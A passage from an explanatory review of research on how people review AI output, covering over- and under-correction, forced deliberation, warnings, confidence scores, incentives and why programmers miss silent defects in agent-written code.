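If the AI has detected something she missed, the right answer is 64%, so her 47% is too low but closer than the 31% she would have reached alone. If the AI has only detected the same shadow she saw, the right answer is still 31%, and the AI has made her estimate worse.

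Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its help but does not by itself do harm. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. A radiologist who learned to give the AI full weight would be right in the first case but would say 64% in the second, further from the truth than before. She needs to know what the AI's prediction adds to her own reading.

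Based on how radiologists behaved in their study, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital should send most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Many more cases would go to radiologists with AI predictions if radiologists learned to combine those predictions correctly with their own readings.

### Changing more than the faults require

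Judges and radiologists choose between answers, but a reviewer of text can also keep the answer and change its wording. Translators know this problem from post-editing, the job of correcting machine translation. Researchers measure post-editing effort by time, typing, and signs of mental effort such as pauses. A common measure of the changes themselves is the edit rate, which is the number of words someone would have to insert, delete, replace or move to turn the machine's version into the final one, divided by the number of words in the final version.

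An edit is necessary if it fixes an error or a breach of the client's instructions. It is preferential if it replaces acceptable wording with wording the translator likes better. Suppose a machine writes "The company has reduced its emissions by half in 2020". English does not use "has reduced" with a year that is over, so the translator must delete "has". That is one edit in a corrected sentence of nine words, a rate of 11%. If she writes "The company halved its emissions in 2020" instead, she makes four edits, three of them preferential, in a corrected sentence of seven words, a rate of 57%.

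The edit rate alone would not show which edits were necessary, because it counts all four alike. It would give a corrected year the same weight as a reworded phrase, although a wrong year does more damage than a clumsy phrase. To separate necessary edits from unnecessary ones, researchers need either the smallest correction that would make the sentence acceptable or independent judges who decide whether each change was needed. The client's instructions matter too, since a change that is unnecessary in an internal memo may be necessary in an advertisement.

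Forecasts allow a simpler test, because we can check whether a change brought the number closer to the truth. The second experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* shows how much people changed the same model's forecasts under different limits on the size of their changes.

| Largest change allowed | Average change by people who chose the model |
|---|---|
| 2 percentiles | 1.33 |
| 5 percentiles | 2.61 |
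| 10 percentiles | 5.00 |

The forecasts had the same faults in all three groups, but people with more freedom to adjust them made bigger changes. The limits explain part of this, because somebody who wanted to move a forecast by 8 percentiles couldn't do so under a limit of 2. But if people had only been correcting the errors they saw, those with the tightest limit should have used nearly all of it. They used two-thirds on average, which surprised Dietvorst and colleagues. One explanation is that people decide how much to edit partly by how much editing seems to be expected.

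Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people often made algorithmic forecasts worse by adjusting them. In their own third experiment, people whose adjustments had been limited made better forecasts in a later round than people who had been free to adjust as much as they liked. Allowing some unneeded edits may still be worthwhile, since people who could make small changes were much more willing to use the model.

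We can't infer from these results what share of the edits to a language model's text is unnecessary, or how often unnecessary edits make it worse. A paragraph has many acceptable versions, unlike a forecast, which has one true value. The evidence on over-editing is thinner than the evidence on accepting wrong output, where experimenters planted errors in emissions figures and diagnoses and measured the damage.

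### Programmers who start again

A programmer who rejects an AI's code and writes her own spends time on both the reading and the writing. A 2025 randomised study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the total time. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 issues, such as bugs and new features, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Lijo reanalysed the public data and reproduced METR's main result, that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. The developers' own estimates of how AI had affected their speed were wrong by about 40 percentage points.

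Discarded code could explain the slowdown. If an issue takes 100 minutes by hand, a developer who spends 19 minutes prompting an AI and reading its code, then deletes the code and starts again, takes 119 minutes, or 19% longer. A developer who keeps all the code and repairs it could take just as long. The completion times don't show how much generated code the developers kept, so we can't use them to work out how often someone replaced code that already worked.

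The data also include the time developers spent on fixes after a colleague reviewed their work, which averaged 14.9 minutes when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it wasn't. That difference could be due to chance. Lijo treats this time as the closest thing in the data to a measure of escaped errors. This time may also include overcorrection work, because a colleague can send back working code over style.

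AI could have slowed the work on average and still helped on most of the issues. Each issue was done only once, with or without AI, and Lijo calculates that the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of them.

The tools in the study date from early 2025. In METR's late-2025 follow-up, developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI by one calculation and 25% less by another. Only nine developers returned, and METR warns that selection may have distorted the comparison, so these figures don't establish a speedup. They are still a good reason not to assume the earlier slowdown applies to newer tools.

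### When a rewrite is justified

A reviewer may have good reasons to replace a draft that turns out to have been correct, such as information that the system lacks. The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, and a tenth of the bail judges beat the algorithm, apparently by using facts that it did not have. Angelova and colleagues also cite a finding by Finkelstein and others that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

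Extra information is not enough, though, since the weaker judges had it too. In another study they cite, Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who often overrode hiring recommendations hired worse employees. A reviewer who says she knew better may well have had more information, but whether it improved her decision has to be tested.

Reviewers also have to answer for what they approve. A lawyer may redraft a sound clause because she will find it easier to defend in court in her own words. This helps her client if it makes the defence better. But responsibility can also change decisions without improving them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their rate of following them returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct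 changed little.

Recommendations can also lower the personal risk of making a decision. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the risk a judge takes in making a decision, perhaps because she can point to the recommendation if the defendant commits a crime. If so, some reviewers reject correct output because they would be blamed for accepting a mistake, and making the AI more accurate would not entirely remove that reason.

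Finally, redoing the work can cost less than checking it when errors are hard to find. An employer can test this by keeping each draft along with the version that replaced it, recording the time spent, and asking assessors to judge both versions without knowing which is which. Suppose that reviewers rewrote 100 drafts and the assessors reached these verdicts:

| | Rewrite is sound | Rewrite has an error |
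|---|---|---|
| **Draft was sound** | 60 | 5 |
| **Draft had an error** | 25 | 10 |

Rewriting cut the number of documents with errors from 35 to 15. A manager who looked only at overcorrection might call most of this work wasteful, because 65 of the drafts were already sound. However, the reviewers did not know in advance which ones were sound. If each rewrite took an hour, the work took 100 hours, or five hours for each error removed.

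The employer also needs to know what checking would have achieved. Suppose other reviewers checked and repaired similar drafts in 20 minutes each, and 20 of their 100 documents still had errors. Rewriting then left errors in five fewer documents but took 4,000 more minutes in total. It was worthwhile only if fixing the errors left in a document would later take more than 800 minutes.

This comparison is fair only if the two groups worked on equally good drafts. Reviewers who choose for themselves will probably rewrite the drafts that look worst, so the employer should assign drafts to checking or rewriting at random. To test whether reviewers rewrote drafts because they knew something the AI didn't, the employer could give the AI that information for a random half of the drafts. If those drafts are better and reviewers rewrite fewer of them, the missing information was probably one of their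 reasons. If reviewers rewrite just as many despite the improvement, a more likely explanation is habit, fear of blame or the effort of checking.

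## Warnings, forced deliberation and incentives

An employer whose reviewers accept too many errors can warn them that the AI makes mistakes, make them stop and think before they accept its output, or pay them for being right. None of these measures makes the output easier to check, the way a page number beside every figure would.

A warning, forced deliberation or an incentive has improved detection if reviewers catch a larger share of errors without wrongly flagging a larger share of correct output. If both rates rise, reviewers may only have become more willing to flag, which telling them to be stricter could also have achieved.

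### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing adds a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick judgement and makes the person reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, with examples such as checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that a doctor must consider another diagnosis before settling on one.

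Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied forced deliberation to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely examine each recommendation and instead form a general view of whether the AI is worth following, which takes less effort. In their experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals. For each one, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both choices, with estimates of the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it wrongly suggested replacing an ingredient that was not the main source of carbohydrate.

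The researchers tested three forcing designs:

- People chose first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

In two other designs, the suggestion and its explanation appeared at once, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. Some people also worked without AI. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

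| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced deliberation reduced undercorrection by 16 percentage points but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Since the AI was right about three-quarters of the meals, these averages imply that people departed from about 28% of its correct suggestions without forcing and 33% with it. On these figures, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 and c fell from about 0.5 to 0.2, which suggests that forcing made people both better at spotting errors and readier to reject the AI's suggestions. These estimates are rough, however, and the rise from 28% to 33% could be due to chance.

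Suppose the same rates held for an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 suggestions, forced deliberation would lead people to accept 8 fewer wrong ones and reject nearly 50 more correct ones.

People in the forcing designs also did much worse than people who had no AI on meals where the AI was wrong. The suggestions had lowered accuracy on those meals by 41 points, and forcing recovered 19 of those points. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but the experiment may have been too small to find a difference.

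Buçinca and colleagues found that people who liked a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, so an employer who lets reviewers vote on an interface may end up with one that leads them to miss more errors. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forced deliberation gave more help to people who enjoy mental effort than to people who don't, when the measure was getting both the ingredient to remove and its substitute right. On the AI's errors, the share of these fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second, though the second rise could be chance. Both groups improved by roughly 20 points at choosing the ingredient to remove.

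### Mixed results from later trials

Other studies of forced deliberation have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three measures meant to force deliberation failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, especially among people who do not enjoy mental effort.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors and language models, cites a 2014 trial by Sherbino and colleagues as evidence that cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic errors by medical students. But according to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, the trial tested training in forcing strategies. The students still had to remember to use the strategies, whereas an interface that withholds the AI's answer for 30 seconds imposes the delay automatically. The same review describes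 a trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors and how to counter them made fewer mistakes on written cases about bipolar disorder in children. Neither trial involved AI.

Forced deliberation can also withhold material that reviewers need to check an answer. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people who saw part of an AI's solution relied less on wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw the complete solution relied on them least. A partial solution makes reviewers think more, but they can't check the missing part for mistakes.

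### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A larger experiment tested whether people should decide before or after they see the AI's suggestion. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. They also asked 153 primary care doctors to diagnose a wider range of skin conditions. They randomly assigned people to one of two orders. Some answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and decided again. Others saw the suggestion from the start, then reconsidered each answer with the AI's output hidden.

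When the AI was wrong, both the public and the doctors did worse if they saw its suggestion before answering. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, quotes Xu's explanation that people who see the recommendation first defer to it more. More deference would also make people accept more correct suggestions, so this result does not show that answering first helps people tell wrong suggestions from right ones. Answering first may only make them more willing to reject suggestions, whether right or wrong.

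Whether answering first can improve detection depends on how good the reviewer's own answers are. Suppose a question has five options and she chooses the right one with probability a. If the AI is right, she disagrees with it whenever she is wrong, which has probability 1 − a. If the AI is wrong, she disagrees unless she happens to choose the same wrong option. When her errors are unrelated to the AI's and spread evenly over the wrong options, that has probability 1 − (1 − a)/4. A disagreement therefore multiplies the odds that the AI is wrong by

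(1 − (1 − a)/4) / (1 − a)

The table applies this to an AI that is wrong 10% of the time.

| Reviewer's accuracy alone | A disagreement multiplies the odds of an AI error by | Chance that the AI is wrong when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (guessing) | 1.0 | 10% |
| 36% | 1.3 | 13% |
| 60% | 2.3 | 20% |
| 90% | 9.8 | 52% |

If a reviewer is only guessing, her disagreement with the AI tells her nothing about whether the AI is wrong, even if she has thought about it for a long time. If she insists on her own answer, she will reject many correct suggestions for each error she catches. But a reviewer who is right 90% of the time has good reason to look again whenever the AI disagrees with her.

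Agreement is less reassuring when the reviewer and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that a second reader makes diagnosis safer only if the two readers do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. A doctor who makes her diagnosis before seeing the AI's keeps it from influencing her, but both may still miss a cancer that looks like a harmless mole.

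Answering before seeing the AI's output also uses up much of the time that review is meant to save. This matters little when a doctor can look at a photograph and record a diagnosis in seconds. But an analyst who had to spend 90 minutes writing a brief before opening the AI's draft would be using the AI to check her work, which would take longer than writing the brief without it.

### General warnings

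A warning such as "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every output, so it doesn't help the reviewer tell which ones are wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested such a warning on 400 people recruited online. Each person answered two multiple-choice questions from a US law school entrance test and estimated two quantities, such as the number of jellybeans in a picture. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. About half of the advice was bad.

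One group saw the AI's advice unchanged. A second saw it with an added sentence telling them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. A third saw advice that did not state the AI's answer directly, so they had to work it out from the reasoning. The last group saw the advice with highlights on words the model was uncertain about.

No intervention significantly changed people's accuracy on either task. Across all groups, people answered 36% of the law questions correctly before the AI's advice and 46% after it. They would have answered about half correctly if they had always copied the AI.

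The warning looks better on another measure, the rate at which people followed good advice divided by the rate at which they followed bad advice. On the law questions, it was the only intervention that raised this ratio significantly, and the researchers attributed the improvement partly to less over-reliance. But a higher ratio does not by itself show better detection. Consider a reviewer before and after a warning that only makes her more suspicious:

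| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Follows good advice | 80% | 40% |
| Follows bad advice | 60% | 20% |
| Ratio | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| d′ | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Her ratio has risen by half, but she is no better at telling good advice from bad, and she now rejects 60% of the good advice. The ratio is therefore a poor substitute for reporting both rates.

On the jellybean questions, people who saw the warning moved their estimates less towards the AI's, but their final estimates were not significantly more accurate. We would expect this if they discounted good and bad advice alike.

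*To Rely or Not to Rely?* also raises the problem of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unnecessary. The researchers expect disclaimers to work best for new users or short interactions. Four questions are too few to test this, and a reviewer at work might see the same disclaimer hundreds of times a day.

### Stated accuracy and confidence scores

Telling reviewers how accurate a system is helps only if the system is about that accurate on their own work. A medical model may score well on a benchmark, a standard set of test cases, and still do badly on a hospital's most difficult patients.

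A confidence score for each output can do more, because reviewers can use it to decide which outputs to check. For this, they need scores that differ between right and wrong outputs. People often ask whether scores are calibrated, meaning that outputs marked 90% are right 90% of the time, but a calibrated system may not provide that difference. Suppose three systems each extract 1,000 figures and each get 100 of them wrong.

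| | Scores shown | Errors | Calibrated? | Shows where to look? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% on all 1,000 | 100 | Yes | No |
| System B | 98% on 800 figures, 58% on 200 | 16 and 84 | Yes | Yes |
| System C | 80% on 800 figures, 70% on 200 | 16 and 84 | No | Yes |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are no more informative than a statement that 10% of its figures are wrong. A reviewer who has time to check only 200 figures will find about 20 errors with System A and 84 with System B. System C's scores are misleading, but she can find the same 84 errors if she checks the figures with the lower score.

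The benefit depends on how much more often a low score appears on wrong figures than on correct ones. In System B, a low score appears on 84% of the wrong figures and about 13% of the correct ones, so it multiplies the odds of an error by about 6.5. System A's score leaves the odds unchanged. The other 16 errors in System B have a score of 98%, and a reviewer who believes the score will probably check them less closely than she would without it.

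The experiments provide little evidence that showing a confidence score protects people from wrong advice. In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure did no better than people who saw only its suggestion and explanation. In the dermatology experiment, members of the public who saw only the AI's prediction and confidence were 8.6 percentage points more accurate than without AI when it was right, and 14.6 points less accurate when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy improved because the AI was right for ten of every twelve photographs, but the score did not stop them from following its errors. No group in that experiment saw the prediction without the score, so we can't tell whether the score made the loss of accuracy smaller or larger.

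### A traffic light for doctors

In June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their earlier trial on doctors and faulty AI advice. Seventy-two doctors, all with training in AI, assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

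Half of the doctors saw the recommendations alone. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, followed by a confidence rating and a coloured light for each case. In Qazi and colleagues' registered plan, three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's accuracy on the datasets, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green at 100%.

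Doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

This is an average over three cases with sound advice and three with faulty advice, and very different effects could produce it. The nudge might have raised scores by 15.2 points on the faulty cases and left the others unchanged. Or it might have raised scores by 20.2 points on the faulty cases and lowered them by 5 on the sound ones, because doctors became suspicious of good advice. If 5% of recommendations were wrong, as they might be in a hospital, the nudge would raise the average score by about 0.8 points under the first pattern and lower it by about 3.7 under the second. The overall result does not show whether the nudge improved detection or only made the doctors more cautious.

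But the coloured light did more than urge caution, because it gave doctors three further opinions on each recommendation, and that evidence could raise d′. The accuracy figure was the more general part of the nudge. Doctors saw either both parts or neither, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Giving some doctors only the accuracy figure and others only the light would separate their effects.

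The light may also have been more reliable than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers planted errors in the recommendations. GPT-5.1 was therefore rating some mistakes that it might not have made itself. A model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to detect, and other models may make the same ones.

### Pay and accountability

Pay can change both how long reviewers check and how readily they flag. If an employer pays a bonus b for each error caught and deducts f for each false flag, a reviewer earns the most on average by flagging any output whose probability of being wrong exceeds f/(b + f). With a bonus of £1 and a deduction of 10p, that threshold is about 9%, which suits an employer for whom a missed error is ten times as bad as a false flag. If the employer deducts nothing for false flags, the reviewer earns the most by flagging everything.

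The right payments can therefore set the reviewer's criterion where the employer wants it, but they improve detection only if the reviewer responds by gathering more evidence. Higher pay reduced over-reliance in the maze experiment, while a very small bonus made no difference to people checking emissions figures. Such a scheme also requires the employer to know the right answers for at least some of the work.

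Accountability makes reviewers bear more of the harm from errors they miss. According to a commentary published by BMJ (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warn that human vigilance is an unreliable safeguard and suggest how to design systems that support it.

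If people weigh the effort of checking against the harm from missed errors, accountability should help mainly where errors are easy to find. An analyst who bears the full harm from a wrong brief has good reason to check it in that case. When errors take an hour to find, holding her responsible may lead her to sign briefs she hasn't checked or to replace drafts that were mostly right.

### When the reviewer doesn't know enough

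More effort helps a reviewer who could recognise an error but has not looked for it. In the meal experiment, people without AI chose the right ingredient for only 49% of the meals the AI got wrong. Even if forced deliberation had removed the AI's influence, people would probably still have got about half of those meals wrong, because they did not know which foods contain the most carbohydrate.

The dermatology research also suggests that knowledge matters. Some members of the public read a written explanation from GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-capable model. Compared with working alone, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Both changes were larger than with any other kind of explanation. The explanations of wrong answers rarely contained made-up symptoms, but they often applied real diagnostic criteria to faint or unclear features. A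 person who has seen few moles cannot easily tell whether one is irregular enough to be suspicious.

By contrast, Columbia DBMI says the primary care doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. This is weak evidence that they resisted the advice. Their task was much harder, and their leading diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time before they saw any advice, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy by much. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is more informative. The students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu attributes this to experts' ability to test the AI's reasons against what they already know. For a less experienced person, Xu says, the explanation "may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

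A lack of knowledge probably also explains why most people in the emissions study rejected the correct figure for BlackBerry. A warning about AI errors would probably have led even more people to reject it, and they would not have learned how companies calculate Scope 2 emissions from a 30-second wait or a larger bonus.

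## How reviewers notice an error

Even a reviewer who knows enough to recognise an error has to find it first. She must suspect that something is wrong, look in the right place, obtain evidence that could expose the error, read that evidence correctly and then repair the output. If she fails at any step, the error remains, and the finished work doesn't show where she failed.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, traced these steps with 36 programmers and an AI coding agent that wrote code directly into their files. Each person did six short Python tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed a set of automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the task's requirements. Participants had to pass the checks before handing in their work, but were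 warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had an outcome, or 39%.

### Where the programmers lost the defect

In one task, the code had to total each member's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations, so it ignored them instead of subtracting them. A programmer who reran the supplied example might see nothing wrong. A test with a cancelled charge would be sensible but would pass, because the code handled those correctly. A $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would expose the defect, because the code would give a balance of $50 instead of zero. The programmer would still have to notice that $50 was wrong, correct how the code handled refunds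 and run it again. She could also find the defect by reading the code.

Dissanayake and colleagues coded what participants did in each of the 71 tasks and recorded how far they got.

| Step | Tasks that reached it | Tasks that stopped there |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | 6, with no check beyond the automatic ones |
| Did some further checking | 65 | 23, with only general checks |
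| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5, after testing for a different fault |
| Obtained evidence that could expose the defect | 35 | 5, after misreading the evidence |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4, without a successful repair |
| Resolved the defect | 26 | |

Participants resolved two more defects without a check aimed at a particular risk, which brings the total to 28.

Most of the failures came early, when programmers had to work out what might be wrong. In 29 of the 43 tasks where the defect escaped, the programmer never examined a risk specific to the task. Once the programmer had done so, 86% to 88% of tasks passed each later step.

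The programmers who failed had usually checked the code in some way. They reran an existing example, or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Such checks take little effort, which may explain their appeal, but they seldom reveal a fault that nobody has thought of. Some participants asked the agent to write tests and then ran them, which can work if the programmer understands which requirements the tests cover. One participant noticed that the supplied example did not test whether the code ignored capital letters, which the task required, and wrote a test that the code failed.

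The five misread results show that programmers can miss an error even when they have good evidence of it. A balance of $50 looks ordinary to someone who hasn't worked out that it should be zero. Working out the right answer before running the test would probably help, because the programmer could then compare the result with it.

The boundaries between these steps are partly a matter of judgement. A second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first 75% of the time. The coding relied on visible actions, so it could miss a programmer who read the code carefully without touching anything. Programmers spent 62% of their time not typing in resolved tasks, compared with 43% in missed ones, so a manager who used keystrokes to measure how closely people were reviewing could mistake careful reviewers for careless ones.

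### Feeling sure and being right

The programmers who missed a defect seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when the programmers had resolved the defect.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. The ratings were not useful for comparing people, because those who generally rated themselves higher did not check more.

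People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference must be time spent on the repair, so we can't conclude that five more minutes of looking would have found the other defects. Comparing tasks also suggests that more time doesn't simply lead to more resolved defects. People spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the refund task, and 9 of 12 resolved the defect. In another task, the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten and the next starting at ten. People spent 8.7 minutes on that task, and only 1 of 12 resolved the defect.

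Participants with more skill in Python resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents did not predict success. Regular use may teach people how to get code from an agent, but it doesn't seem to teach them where the code is likely to be wrong.

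After the first three tasks, participants saw whether their solutions had worked, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, since they had already done so in 92% of tasks. The clearest change was that, when they had evidence that could expose the defect, they recognised it more often, in 19 of 20 tasks in the second round compared with 11 of 15 in the first.

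One participant said that failing a task in the first round had made the questions seem like possible traps. Someone who expects traps would be quicker to suspect an odd result, but might also "fix" code that works. The paper does not report how often participants flagged errors in the correct tasks. The gain may therefore come partly from a greater readiness to call something an error, and partly from practice with this kind of task.

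### What makes a reviewer suspicious

Most of the programmers stopped before they suspected anything specific, so it helps to know what prompts suspicion. The table lists five kinds of cue, with examples from checking emissions figures.

| Cue | Example | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | The form rejects a figure because it contains a letter | Only to see the message |
| Clash with expectation | A small bakery appears to emit more than an airline | A rough idea of what is plausible |
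| Internal inconsistency | The three scopes do not add up to the stated total | Time to compare parts of the output |
| Mismatch with a source | The AI gives 869, but the report has 533 for that year | The source, and the right place in it |
| Broken rule | The figure leaves out a subsidiary that the rules include | The rule, and the knowledge to apply it |

The cues lower in the table generally require more of the reviewer. This fits the results for emissions figures, where people caught most of the misspelled numbers but fewer than a third of the broken rules.

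**Visible failures.** A reviewer who sees a check fail knows that there is a fault and often where it is. Before the programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several said they looked closely only once something had gone wrong. One recalled an AI citing an article that did not exist, and said this "snapped me out of it".

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure can also make people check the next output more closely, and that a single success can undo this. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between.

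The researchers acknowledge that 11 tasks from only six people are too few to settle the matter. The explanation that participants' extra care merely wore off also doesn't quite fit. Participants resolved about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so they should have returned to roughly that rate, not fallen to 9%. Either the correct task left them more trusting than they had been at the start, or these six people happened to do badly.

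Reviewers may notice an error because the output clashes with what they expect. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about whether and how they checked AI output, 11% said they checked when it looked suspicious or absurd or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait until something looks suspicious may never check an output whose errors are all hard to spot.

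Expectations are most useful to someone who knows the subject well. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. It reports that the agents often found faults through code and logs, while the person looked at charts of the results and judged whether they made physical and scientific sense. The person caught 12% of the specialist agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. These percentages come from a record of corrections, so they leave out errors that nobody noticed.

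Relying on expectations also produces false flags, which is probably why most people in the emissions study rejected the correct figure for BlackBerry.

**Mismatches with a source.** By comparing an output with its source, a reviewer can find errors that don't look odd. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 25% of respondents said they compared AI output with other sources, such as websites. But a reviewer can still miss an error when every part of the output seems to match.

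*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) gives an example of a faulty assertion written by an AI. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. This one checks a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. When the function answers yes, the assertion looks for such a pair, skipping pairs with equal values to avoid comparing a number with itself. But if the list contains the number 2 twice, those two entries are a close pair, so the function rightly answers yes. The assertion skips them and raises an error if they were the only close pair. Each piece of the assertion resembles a phrase in the function's description, so a reader who checks the pieces one by one can easily approve it.

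Kaufman and Murali asked 86 programmers to judge assertions that older OpenAI models had written. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones, which implies a d′ of about 0.6. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Ten other programmers thought aloud as they worked and often compared the assertion with the documentation clause by clause. To catch the error in the example, a programmer has to work out what the assertion would do in a specific case, such as a list with a repeated number.

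### Why fluent text gives less away

Careless writing used to be a useful cue that a report had other errors. Someone who rushes a report may both mistype words and copy figures from the wrong column, so a page full of typos is a reason to check the figures.

Suppose that 30% of human-written reports with a wrong figure also contain a typing mistake, compared with 10% of reports whose figures are all correct. Finding a typing mistake then triples the odds that a figure is wrong. Now suppose an AI makes typing mistakes in 1% of its reports, whether or not the figures are correct. Finding a typing mistake in one of these reports leaves the odds unchanged, and so does finding none. The AI may make fewer factual errors than the human writer, but checking for typing mistakes no longer helps the reviewer find them.

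Reviewers may keep using surface errors to judge whether a text is accurate after this stops being useful. In this example, clean prose in a human report is mildly reassuring because it lowers the odds of a wrong figure by about a fifth. A reviewer who is equally reassured by clean AI text will check it less than she should. Many people do know that AI text can be clean and wrong, but this general knowledge doesn't help them find the wrong sentence. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 30% thought that generative AI never makes typing or grammatical mistakes, while only 11% thought that it never gets facts wrong.

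An AI's explanation can add to the problem, since it is usually as fluent as the work it describes. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, most of the assertions came with a plain-English comment, but these comments did not improve the programmers' judgement overall. Poor comments, which described the assertion inaccurately or incompletely, led to less accurate judgements than good ones. Poor comments also raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for assertions with no comment.

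*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends training reviewers to tell fluent output from correct output and to know which kinds of error to expect. The second recommendation addresses the step where most of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study stopped. A reviewer who knows that coding agents often mishandle cases at the boundary of a rule has a reason to test two back-to-back classes.

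### Rare errors

A reviewer may know what an error looks like and still miss it because she rarely sees one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People were much worse at finding the tool when few pictures contained one. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people in such experiments can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of searches or fewer.

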